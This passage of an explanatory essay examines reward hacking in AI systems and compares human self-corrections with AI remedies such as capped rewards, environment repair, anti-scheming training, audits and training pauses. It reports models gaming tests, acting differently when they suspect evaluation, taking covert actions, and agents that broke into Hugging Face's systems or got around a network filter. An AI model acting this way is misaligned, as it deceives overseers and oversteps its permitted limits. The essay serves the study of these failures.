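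Before training, four models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters scored badly on both measures and had no such gap. Reinforcement learning then produced one. In the boat race, the two larger models ended with an observed score of about 22 and a hidden score near 0, out of about 50. In the supervisor puzzle, two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 observed and 10 hidden, while the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap as narrower in the larger model, but in these rounded figures it is about 15 points for both. The larger model did serve the designers' purpose better, even with a similar gap. Its training on these two puzzles also stopped early because of the cost.

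Çağatan and Zhao blame the models' initial competence. A language model can read the grid and head for the nearest reward from the start, so training strengthens that habit before the model has tried anything else. If they are right, an agent with a little skill can do worse than one with none, because the unskilled agent would sometimes find the intended route by chance.

Even the smallest model learned the back-and-forth trick in the boat race, which takes almost no skill. A model of the same size hardly ever hacked Beigi's programming tests, where disguising an object as the right answer requires knowing how the programming language compares objects. How capable a model must be before it starts hacking probably depends on how hard the loophole is to use. Pan's abrupt shifts would then mark the points at which agents become able to use a particular loophole.

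### Models that train to reason

Since late 2024, developers have made models more capable partly by using reinforcement learning to train them to reason, mostly on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answers. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four open models before and after such training in eight settings, most of which had nothing to do with code. In one setting, a customer service bot is supposed to end every conversation by inviting the customer to rate it. Leaving out the invitation more often for angry customers counts as specification gaming.

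All four models gamed their instructions more after the training. The increases ranged from 32 to 170 percent, so a rate of 10 percent would rise to between 13 and 27 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. Greater ability may explain part of the increase, because some models got stuck on the more complicated tasks before training and never reached the point where they could cheat.

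Letting a finished model reason for longer had a weaker effect. Six models all gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but in three of them the difference could be due to chance. Two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning, which doesn't fit the idea that gaming increases steadily with reasoning.

The DeepSeek models in Thaman's table fit the same pattern. DeepSeek built V3 and R1-Zero from the same base model but trained R1-Zero mainly by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's exploit rate was 13.9 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for V3, though their later training also differed in other ways. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, calls the comparison suggestive and warns against pooling hacking rates from different benchmarks or treating them as an effect of model size.

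Thaman finds the same contrast within other companies, but one of his examples depends on how the models are sorted. He treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a hacking rate of 3.9 percent, as leaning more toward reasoning than Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a rate of 0 percent. If the same two models are sorted by date, hacking disappears as Anthropic's models become more capable.

### Ability without use

A low hacking rate can mean that a model can't hack or that it can but rarely does. Beigi and colleagues tried to separate the two by showing each model finished solutions and asking whether they were correct, whether a weak test would accept them, and why. During training, the 14-billion-parameter model learned first to recognize correct solutions, then to predict what the test would accept, and then to explain the loopholes. It began hacking regularly only about 60 steps later. An 8-billion-parameter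 version of Llama 3 explained the loopholes best of the models compared, yet it hacked less than the other models trained to follow instructions.

They then switched a model that was already hacking 40 percent of the time to the complete tests, so hacking was no longer rewarded. This reduced the rate to 3 percent but hardly changed the model's ability to explain the loopholes. When they restored the flawed tests, regular hacking returned after 22 training steps, compared with 164 the first time.

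A model can also behave well because it lacks ability. Another of the grid puzzles has a tile that might switch the agent off, and the designers wanted agents not to avoid it. A large Qwen model scored nearly perfectly on the hidden measure, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect. A more capable model that understood the tile might score worse.

These results suggest that the ability to hack rewards generally grows with capability, which is nearly inevitable if using a loophole takes skill. The tendency to hack depends much more on training and on how hard it is to do the task honestly. Wang and colleagues write that the risks of reward hacking "scale directly with model capabilities". This is plausible as a claim about ability, but it conflicts with the results for Claude if it means that more capable finished models hack more often.

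### Fewer cases and more harm

None of these benchmarks measures harm. A made-up summary of a missing article and an attempt to disable a test each count as one case, and both happen in a closed test environment where they harm no one.

The total harm is the number of tasks multiplied by the hacking rate and by the average damage per hack. Suppose an older system does 1,000 tasks a day and hacks 5 percent of them, and each hack takes an hour to put right, for a daily loss of 50 hours. Its successor hacks only 1 percent of its tasks, but people trust it with 20,000 a day and with more important work, so each hack takes 10 hours to put right. The daily loss rises to 2,000 hours even though the hacking rate is lower.

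More capable systems also tend to get access to more tools and accounts, so a single hack can affect more systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that tests advanced AI, concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. One incident can't establish a rate, but no 2022 model could have hacked a reward this way. A benchmark that counted the break-in as a single case would leave out most of what made it serious.

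Systematic evidence on severity is scarce. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of dangerous behavior in AI systems, two of which concerned reward hacking. They rated the evidence on reward hacking "weakly plausible", meaning it points toward a real risk but has serious limitations. Hacking was infrequent in both studies, and neither showed that it arises under natural conditions. The review covers systems only up to mid-2025, so its findings may not hold for newer ones.

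### Developers who respond

As their models improve, developers also try to reduce hacking by repairing loopholes, changing rewards and training models not to cheat, and a company has more reason to do this after its model has embarrassed it. According to Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Anthropic said Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote programs to fit the tests partly because its training had rewarded this. Later Claude models were more capable and hacked less, but Anthropic also knew about the problem by then, so outsiders can't tell how much of the decline came from greater capability and how much from Anthropic's awareness of the problem.

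Confounding can also push the trend upward. Reasoning training raises both capability and the rate of hacking, so the two could rise together even if capability alone had no effect on the tendency to hack. The trend also depends on the tests. Thaman got far fewer exploits from the same models by tightening the test environment, so a more secure benchmark would show a decline even if the models hadn't changed.

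Some hacking may also escape detection. In Thaman's tests, among models that reveal their reasoning, 72 percent of exploits came with an explicit justification, often presenting the shortcut as ordinary efficiency. Anyone who relied on reading the reasoning would have missed the other 28 percent. Thaman's detector also uses rules based on known tricks, so a more inventive model could appear to hack less even if it hacked more.

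A clean test would compare models that differ in capability but are trained the same way, with the same loopholes and no countermeasures, on tasks equally hard for each model. The experiments with small models come closest, but the researchers reported hacking rates by size only up to 14 billion parameters and chose the loopholes in advance. Companies could run the test on their largest models by deliberately training some of them badly, but this would be very expensive.

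Such a test would also need a trustworthy measure of capability, and hacking can corrupt that as well. METR rates a model by its time horizon, the number of hours a skilled human would need for tasks the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. That uncertainty makes it impossible to say precisely how a model's hacking compares with a weaker model's.

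## Which human corrections have counterparts in AI training and oversight?

Food becomes less rewarding as a person gets full, but ordinary reinforcement learning keeps rewarding higher scores unless developers add a limit. Developers also have rough equivalents of genetic adaptation, self-control, custom, law and medicine, and researchers have tested several in experiments.

### Satiety: capped rewards, penalties and stopping early

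Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested a cap that takes effect gradually. A reward model scores the new answer, r, and a reference answer, r_ref. Training then uses this reward:

1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

An answer earns a reward of 0.5 when it scores the same as the reference, 0.73 when it scores 1 point higher, and 0.95 when it scores 3 points higher. The reward never exceeds 1, so an answer that scores 10 points higher earns only slightly more than one that scores 3 points higher.

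Researchers trained a model with 2 billion parameters with and without a cap on reward. Another AI system then compared each version's answers with those the model gave before this training. After adjustment for length, the version trained with the cap won 70.8 percent of comparisons, while the version trained without it won 0.1 percent, although its reward had kept climbing.

Another limit clipped rewards more than one standard deviation from their average, and the model trained with it won no comparisons. A likely reason is that the limit rose with the rewards, much as tolerance leads an opioid user to take larger doses. The gradual cap also worked partly for a reason unrelated to satiety. Some training methods use a second network to predict rewards, and extreme rewards disrupt its predictions. The cap helped less with a method that has no such network.

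Developers can also penalize a model for straying from a reference model, usually the version they started with. They then train it to maximize

average reward − β × D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model gives it. D_KL, the *KL divergence*, is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the model's answers, and β sets the size of the penalty. According to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), the best policy under this rule gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

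Suppose the reference model cheats 1 percent of the time, and cheating earns 1 point more than honest work. If β is 0.5, the best policy cheats about 7 percent of the time, and if β is 0.1, it cheats more than 99 percent of the time. If cheating and honest work earn the same, the rate stays at 1 percent. The penalty favors the reference model's behavior, good or bad, whereas satiety depends on how much an animal has already consumed.

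Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can also fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed. The reward models they measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, so this is mainly a risk for future rewards.

The simplest limit is to stop training early. In Gao and colleagues' formula, true quality peaks at a distance of α/(2β), which is 2 in the earlier example. Here β is a constant in their formula, not the size of the penalty. But they could estimate α and β only because they had a "gold" model to measure true quality. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.

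Developers can still watch for signs of reward hacking. In experiments reported in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), using a reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop training worked better than using a KL penalty. But stopping training differs from finishing a meal because the model keeps whatever shortcuts it has already learned and can use them in every later task.

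*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes a limit applied after training. The method selects answers that are good enough on secondary goals and do as well as possible on the main goal, which has no upper limit.

A capped reward can also fail. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained simulated agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. The agents earned reward for reaching the goal and for relieving three needs that grew over time. They lost reward whenever the needs grew, so relief could add at most 0.75 per attempt. Metoyer then added an action that reset the needs to zero and did nothing else, like a button that switches off hunger. The agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the button, but in only 2 with it.

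Agents that relied on the button earned about 0.7 points per attempt, less than half of what the best route to the goal would have earned. They pressed it on 6 to 27 percent of their moves, depending on the setting, compared with 14 percent for an agent moving at random, so they weren't pressing it compulsively. Metoyer concludes that they never learned the task and kept acting almost at random. Subtracting 0.1 points per press restored success in all 20 runs, while subtracting 0.01 did so in only 3.

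The grid is tiny, and Metoyer's predictions failed for 9 of 23 hypotheses. But the experiment weakens the assumption that capping a reward makes it safe by limiting what an AI can gain from cheating. Similarly, an animal that could end its hunger without eating might never learn to hunt, even if hunger were a mild drive.

### Genetic adaptation: repairing the task and retraining

Training strengthens whatever earned a reward, much as selection favors useful gene variants. So if a flawed test rewards cheating, developers can fix the test and train again.

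Flawed tests are common. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) reports that leading models could cheat on 323 of 1,968 agent tasks, or 16 percent, without seeing the code that checked their work. It describes a loop in which one AI system attacks the checker, a second patches it, and a third confirms that an honest solution still passes. Without the third, the second could prevent cheating by making the checker reject everything. Zeng, Zhong and Zhang (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, found that weaker models running such a loop could make checkers much harder for stronger models to fool. This matters because developers need tests that will hold up against models they haven't built yet.

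Some loopholes become apparent only during training. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned to fill its output with increasingly complex code until the AI judge wrongly approved it. Adding a style check stopped this.

*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that makes such repairs continuously. When a model cheats, the system lets it keep the reward for that attempt, so that training doesn't teach it to hide the trick, but patches the task for later attempts. In 20 controlled experiments, this reduced reward hacking from 36.9 to 0.06 percent. The share of new problems that the model solved within eight attempts rose from 21.7 to 46.7 percent.

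The choice of flaw to repair also matters. In *Wrong the Same Way*, two patches that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. Training tended to suppress tricks that worked on few tasks and amplify those that worked on many. Removing 100 errors that share one trick may therefore help much more than removing 100 unrelated ones.

More training without repair can make the problem worse, as it did in Çağatan and Zhao's grid puzzles. They also tried crediting individual steps more precisely, encouraging exploration in the instructions, and making the agents' choices more random, but none of these closed the gap between observed and hidden scores.

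Human genes adapted to milk, which stayed the same. AI developers change the environment, which is closer to what manufacturers did when they changed their recipes under Britain's soft drinks levy. Retraining is also much faster than natural selection, but it may leave the old ability intact, as it did in the model that Beigi and colleagues retrained on sound tests.

### Self-control: reasoning about written principles

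OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an attempt to teach models restraint. OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, to train its o3 and o4-mini models to read a set of principles and reason about them before acting. The principles forbid covert action and deception, and require a model to report violations and to refuse a task openly if it can't comply.

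The researchers then counted covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. Such actions overlap with reward hacking, for example when a model claims to have finished work it hasn't done. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

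The improvement was smaller in conversations resembling ordinary use, where deception fell from 31.4 to 14.2 percent. OpenAI measured deception differently there and doesn't fully know why the rate fell less. The models may have behaved better in the other tests because they recognized them as tests. After the training, the models mentioned being evaluated more often in their written reasoning. Covert actions increased when researchers removed such remarks and decreased when they added them. Part of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

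A person who resists heroin for fear of losing his wife has his own reason to resist, but the models' principles came from OpenAI. This training is therefore more like drilling students in an honor code. Some will come to believe in it, and others will learn to tell when teachers are watching. The training also doesn't include self-binding of the kind Odysseus used when he asked his crew to tie him up. Developers decide which tools the model can use.

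### Custom: norms in text and among developers

Language models learn from human writing, so they pick up what people consider fair, polite or shameful before any training with rewards. Further training on a narrow task can disturb these norms. Jan Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure computer code also began to lie and give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects, an effect called *emergent misalignment*.

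Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested three remedies: mixing harmless examples into the training, training the model on harmless conversations afterwards, and adding an instruction during training that made the bad behavior seem expected. The last method, *inoculation prompting*, relies on something much like custom. Because the rules of poker allow bluffing, people who bluff in a game don't conclude that lying is acceptable everywhere.

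All three remedies worked on the usual tests, but some of the bad behavior was only hidden. When a fifth of the training examples were insecure code, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of ordinary questions, but the rate was 22.3 percent when researchers asked for answers in a format resembling code. In another experiment, training led GPT-4.1 to say it was Hitler in 31 percent of its answers to questions in a particular format. Inoculation reduced this almost to zero in most runs. But when the inoculation instruction appeared, the rate was close to 100 percent, and even an instruction to do the opposite could bring the behavior back.

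The remedies still did some good. After 10,000 harmless conversations, only 0.41 percent of answers in the code-like format were misaligned. People also behave differently in different settings, like the soldiers who stopped using heroin after leaving Vietnam. But a person's friends have some idea which settings are dangerous for him, while a tester may have no reason to ask a model for an answer that looks like code.

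Developers are forming their own norms. OpenAI and a broad group of researchers have recommended that developers avoid training methods that make a model's written reasoning less revealing. OpenAI has also begun testing models with other laboratories. A developer that breaks such a norm may gain an advantage, just as a company would by making its game slightly more addictive. Norms against smoking spread partly because anyone in a restaurant could see and smell a cigarette, but few outsiders can see how a company trains its models.

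### Law and institutions: audits, safety cases and pauses

A checker's scores can't reveal all of its mistakes. If it accepts both a correct program and an incorrect one that passes the tests, both earn the same reward, and more scores won't distinguish them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) establishes limits of this kind and tests using audits to correct the training. In a language model whose correctness was falling while its reward rose, the audits reversed the decline.

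Random audits are less likely to catch rare faults. If 5 percent of accepted answers are hacks, an auditor who recognizes every hack has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 100. If only 0.1 percent are hacks, the same auditor's chance is below 10 percent.

Outside organizations can audit whole systems too. Apollo led the evaluations in the OpenAI study and had limited access to the models' written reasoning. But OpenAI was Apollo's partner and decided how much access it got, whereas a food inspector doesn't need a restaurant's permission to inspect it.

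A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. A safety case for AI would have to rest partly on test results, and it would be weak if the model behaved differently in tests than in use. Developers can also monitor systems in use and stop them when something looks wrong. But if they train a model to avoid setting off the monitor, it may learn to hide bad behavior instead of giving it up.

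The most drastic corrections so far came in 2026. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in the company's higher-risk training. In September, an agent that OpenAI was training got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a broader pause in training its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

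OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it didn't reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

These corrections took weeks or months, while correcting for cigarettes took about 50 years. But the companies imposed them on themselves and can decide when to end them. A pause limits harm while it lasts, but it narrows a proxy gap only if developers use the time to repair something. Because nobody ran a comparison, we can't tell how much reward hacking the pauses prevented. A company that pauses alone may also fall behind its rivals, which is the same problem that the conditional part of Meta's social media settlement addresses.

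Shelving the model was more like testing a product before selling it than like Britain's restrictions on gin, which came only after people had been drinking it for years. The model's fault appeared before the public could use the model.

### Corrective medicine: AI that fixes AI

Semaglutide uses one technology to limit the harm done by another. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows program, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried something similar. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to run automated researchers that tried to train other models out of ten faults, including flattery, deception, reward hacking and inventing unsupported facts.

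Five automated researchers worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor and shared the score with the others. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general ability.

For all ten faults, the best-scoring method also improved results on a test the automated researchers had never seen. Selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the improvements were far from complete. In trial runs on flattery, the full system closed 23 to 29 percent of the gap to a perfect score.

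Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults, and the automated researchers overtook the best human idea for each fault after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the automated researchers because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead was luck.

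In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's score on a broad behavioral test to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full training. This experiment is more relevant to the future, when developers may have to use weaker systems to correct more capable ones.

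Unlike semaglutide, which has no appetite of its own, the automated researchers had a form of the fault they were treating. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, the automated researchers resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the automated researchers weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

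Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research could go wrong even without cheating. Much safety research calls for judgments that are hard to check, so automated researchers could make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe system. Wang and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a model and its evaluator adapt to each other until they share blind spots. Chen's team avoided the hardest judgments by choosing faults that researchers already knew how to measure.

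The effect may also wear off, as semaglutide's does. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

### Whose goal does a correction serve?

A woman who takes semaglutide usually wants to be healthier or thinner, not to have more grandchildren, and she may also use contraception. Most human corrections bring behavior back in line with aims that people hold on reflection, or that families and governments hold for them. Genetic adaptation is the main exception, because selection favors whichever genes spread. If Ev, the imaginary designer in Byrnes's story, came back, she would find that people had curbed many of their excesses but still didn't share her goal.

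AI overseers, like Ev, want a system that has departed from their intentions to return to them. This makes the human record of self-correction less reassuring than it looks. The decline of smoking shows that people can resist a tempting product in favor of their own aims. An AI system that corrected itself in the same way might only become more consistent in pursuing aims its developers never intended.

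Few human corrections steer someone back toward another party's goal. Australia's social media ban comes closer than dieting does, because adults set the limit and many of the children found ways around it, but the ban is meant to benefit the children. Animal breeding is a better match for AI training because breeders shape dogs and cattle for their own purposes, though the animals can't study the breeders' plans.

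Overseers also disagree with each other. A company may want a chatbot that people keep using, while the public may want one that tells people when they are wrong. The methods described here bring a model back to what its developers chose to reward or test, so even if they work perfectly, they don't fix a flaw in that choice.

### What has no counterpart

People sometimes want to be corrected. Smokers ask doctors for help, and some put money at risk to make themselves quit. The nearest AI equivalent is OpenAI's rule that models should report their own violations. The comparison holds even though the rule comes from training, since people also learn many of their values from others. But a smoker who wants to quit still wants to when no doctor is present, and the experiments so far can't show that a model's restraint lasts when it has no reason to suspect a test.

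Human products also spread slowly enough that harm to early users can warn others. Cigarettes took decades to become a mass habit, and people differed in how much they smoked and how badly it harmed them. A developer can release one model to millions of people at once, and every copy has the same flaw. The developer can also fix the model quickly, as when OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, but only after someone has noticed the problem.

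The gap is harder to notice when no one visibly suffers. Londoners could see what gin did to their neighbors, and a drinker can tell from a hangover that he drank too much. Reward hacking raises the number developers are watching, so it looks like success until someone measures the result another way. A user flattered by a chatbot may also leave the conversation pleased.

| Human correction | AI counterpart | Result | Main difference |
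|---|---|---|---|
| Satiety | Capped rewards, KL penalty, early stopping | Fu and colleagues: 70.8% of comparisons won with a cap, 0.1% without. Metoyer: a capped reward failed in 78 of 80 runs | Limits learning, but doesn't make a finished model lose interest |
| Genetic adaptation | Repairing tasks and retraining | *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*: hacking fell from 36.9% to 0.06% | Developers change the environment, and the old ability may remain |
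| Self-control | Reasoning about written principles | OpenAI: covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3, partly perhaps because it recognized tests | The principles come from the developer |
| Custom | Norms learned from text; norms among developers | Dubiński and colleagues: three remedies hid some misbehavior | Behavior can depend on cues that testers don't know |
| Law and institutions | Audits, safety cases, pauses | *Verifier Errors in RLVR*: audits reversed a fall in correctness. Effect of the 2026 pauses unknown | Companies mostly impose the limits on themselves |
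| Medicine | Automated safety researchers | Chen and colleagues: improvement on all ten faults, cheating in 2.4% of attempts | The treatment can share the patient's fault |
| Wish to be corrected | None shown to last outside tests | – | People can seek help unprompted |
| Slow spread | None | – | All copies of a model share a flaw at once |
| Visible suffering | None | – | Reward hacking looks like success |

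## What follows for AI if either trend continues?

People have kept inventing stronger ways to satisfy their drives, but most people have avoided the extremes. Either trend could carry over to AI. If the growth in options matters more, a small error in an AI system's goals will do more harm as the system becomes more capable, but if restraint matters more, the error will stay small.

### Two arguments from one history

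The *growing-error argument* has four premises:

1. Training gives an AI system goals that differ slightly from what its developers intended.
2. More capable systems can bring about outcomes further from anything in their training.
3. The further an outcome is from training, the more the system's goals and the developers' intentions can disagree about it.
4. The system acts on its own goals, and nobody corrects it in time.

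It concludes that an error too small to notice in a weak system can be disastrous in a strong one. The *contained-error argument* also has four:

1. Training on many human examples brings a system's goals close to human ones.
2. A capable system can recognize that an extreme outcome is bad.
3. It holds many goals at once, so one faulty goal rarely decides what it does.
4. The system or its overseers correct the remaining errors before the harm becomes irreversible.

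As in the earlier model of choosing food by taste, more options alone don't make a small error large. If the distributions are normal, a system whose goal correlates 0.99 with what its developers want gets on average 99 percent of the value a perfect chooser would get, however many options it has.

The result is different if the system's goal leaves out something that hardly mattered in training. Suppose the system maximizes some quantity x, while the true value of the outcome is x − x²/1000. If training covered values of x up to 10, x and the true value never differed by more than 1 percent there. But the true value peaks when x is 500, falls to zero at 1,000 and is minus 2,000 at 2,000. The system would therefore do no net harm until x passed 1,000, which is 100 times the highest value in training. Getting there would take almost seven years if the system's reach doubled every year, or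 almost seven months if it doubled every month.

Having many goals helps if they fail independently. If each of five goals would make a system reject 60 percent of bad extremes, about 1 percent would get past all five. But if the system learned all five from the same human ratings, they could all miss the same ones, and as many as 40 percent might get through.

### How wrong can an AI's goals be?

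In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace looks for gaps in the argument that superhuman AI will probably cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. One gap is that slightly wrong values need not be catastrophic. People's values differ, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how a long reflection went, so human values span a range. If an AI's goals fell within that range, the result should be no worse for you, on average, than a future that other people chose.

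Grace adds that incentives can produce acceptable behavior across a wider range of values. Most cruel people, for example, behave acceptably most of the time because it is in their interest. She expects this range to be narrower for advanced AI, which would have less to fear from others.

Grace then asks how far a trained system's values would be from human values. Training on limited examples would cause some error, but more data would reduce it. A worse possibility is a system that understands its situation and pretends to share its developers' goals until it is free to pursue its own. Its goals could be almost anything. If developers can avoid creating such a system, Grace thinks the remaining error may be very small.

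Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile. If a description of what people want left out boredom, for example, the best future might appear to be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that a person writing down values from memory might make this mistake, just as a child might draw a face without a nose. But image generators that learn from many photographs hardly ever leave out the nose.

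But an image generator produces typical faces and doesn't search for the most extreme one. A system can learn a concept well from examples and still be wrong about extreme cases. In 2014, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for images that an image-recognition network would score highly. Some of the images they found looked like television static, yet the network classified them as familiar objects with almost total confidence. Gao and colleagues found a similar problem when they optimized language models against a learned reward.

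Grace's case therefore also depends on her claim that AI systems need not search for extremes. She describes a range of systems, from a thermostat to a machine that builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. No real system can be a perfect maximizer, because the calculations would be impossibly long. If systems near the mining-empire end tend to do damage, buyers will prefer something milder. Grace concedes that buyers would still choose systems more relentless than is good for society, since other people would suffer some of the damage. She also points out that many goals are short-term. Someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game has no reason to stop and gather resources.

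In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply that existing work answers Grace's objections or that a slightly different version of the argument for AI existential risk avoids them. They think current methods of aligning AI are probably not enough to prevent a catastrophe.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (2024), written mainly by Grace, describes a more specific difficulty. A utilitarian and a Christian may both work to reduce poverty today. With far more power, the utilitarian might replace people with systems that produce pleasure efficiently, while the Christian might devote most of the world's resources to glorifying God. Each would see the other's future as a terrible loss. The page quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who argues that moral systems agree about ordinary cases because people use those same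 cases to judge every system.

This doesn't refute Grace's claim that a slightly misaligned AI may be no worse than another person in charge, but it makes the claim less comforting, because another person with unlimited power might be very bad. People might agree more after long reflection, as acknowledged on the page. Also, no one has yet had enough power to ignore everyone else's objections.

### Is evolution a fair comparison?

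Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison between evolution and AI training. What an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes pass to the next generation. Humans also pass on some of what they learn by teaching each other. Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. He calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning survives in culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

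On Pope's account, human abilities jumped because culture let people use learning that had previously gone to waste. AI developers already put most of their computing power into training one large model, so he sees no similar untapped source of gains.

He also denies that modern people are an example of a trained system that goes wrong in new conditions. People learn from birth in their own surroundings, and a child who grows up with candy learns to want it. He therefore treats a forager and an office worker as two separate training runs.

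This is a good objection to predicting a sudden jump in AI abilities from human history. It is weaker against the proxy gap, since adults also meet new temptations after their habits have formed. Some soldiers, for example, first tried heroin as adults in Vietnam. But they kept learning from the new reward, so their experience isn't a clean example of a system that has finished learning and then meets new conditions either.

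Byrnes's imaginary designer, Ev, is a closer comparison, because she sets the rewards and leaves the rest to lifetime learning, much as an AI developer does. Pope finds lifetime learning more informative than evolution, though he considers that a very low bar. Byrnes's comparison probably fits future systems better than current chatbots because, as Heylighen notes, a language model's internal settings don't change after training, so it doesn't keep learning from its users as a person would.

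In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich dispute another evolutionary argument, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's prediction that natural selection will make AI systems selfish and hungry for power. They accept that AI development may meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit the differences. But dog breeding meets these conditions too, and it has produced many meek and obedient animals because breeders decide which dogs have puppies. Developers have similar control over AI systems such as GPT-5, which didn't arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild.

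Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated systems can be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs and an army could commission lethal AI. They also agree with Hendrycks in one case, where AI systems begin copying themselves without human supervision. Such systems could "go feral", and competition among them could then favor selfishness.

Deliberate breeding can still open a proxy gap. Breeders who wanted flat-faced dogs produced pugs and bulldogs that struggle to breathe, which nobody wanted. Heylighen expects something similar from AI. He thinks selection for usefulness makes systems submissive rather than domineering, and he worries that submissive systems will confirm their users' unhealthy beliefs.

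### Scoring seven human goals

In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the pseudonymous blogger dynomight tries to judge how well evolved goals have survived modern life. He takes seven goals from a 2010 revision of Maslow's hierarchy of needs and scores each from 0 to 10, where 10 means people pursue the goal as strongly as their ancestors did. He says he made up the scores.

| Goal | Score | Main reason for the score |
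|---|---|---|
| Food, warmth and other bodily needs | 9.5 | Few people risk starving or freezing, but many eat badly |
| Safety from violence and accidents | 9 | People handle uncertain risks, such as traffic, less well |
| Friends and family | 6 | Most adults could make more friends, and television is a partial substitute |
| Status | 10 | He sees no loss of interest |
| Finding a mate | 8 | Technology offers substitutes, and other activities compete |
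| Keeping a mate | 8 | Very uncertain |
| Raising children | 7 | Birth rates are falling, but many people go to great lengths to have children |

The average is 8.2, which dynomight calls remarkably high. He sees two opposite ways to read it.

One explanation is that evolution failed because it gave people the wrong set of goals. A man who wanted to spread his genes would donate sperm as often as possible, and one Dutch donor may have 1,000 children. Hardly anyone wants to do this, however strongly they pursue the seven goals. But sperm donation may be an exception, and birth rates may be falling simply because people don't care enough about raising children.

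The other reading is that evolution did surprisingly well. People invented reliable contraception and still went on having children, sometimes through difficult fertility treatments. But dynomight argues that men's neglect of sperm donation is too large a failure to excuse. He also gives culture much of the credit, since parents teach their children to value family. An AI system might have no such support. He fears that if AI systems developed their own culture, ideas that encouraged them to copy themselves would spread best.

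The average can't settle the question, even if the scores are right, because a population that had completely stopped raising children would still average 7.2. The scores also mostly measure whether people still pursue a goal, not whether pursuing it still brings the benefit it once did. Tyre's case about status had the same weakness.

One reader of the essay suggests a more hopeful possibility. People may have found so many ways to cheat their drives that natural selection could not block each one separately, and instead favored a general reluctance to accept substitutes for things like friendship and children. The reader offers no evidence that this happened, but researchers could test a similar idea in AI by training a system against many known loopholes and checking whether it also avoids new ones.

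### Where AI differs from human history

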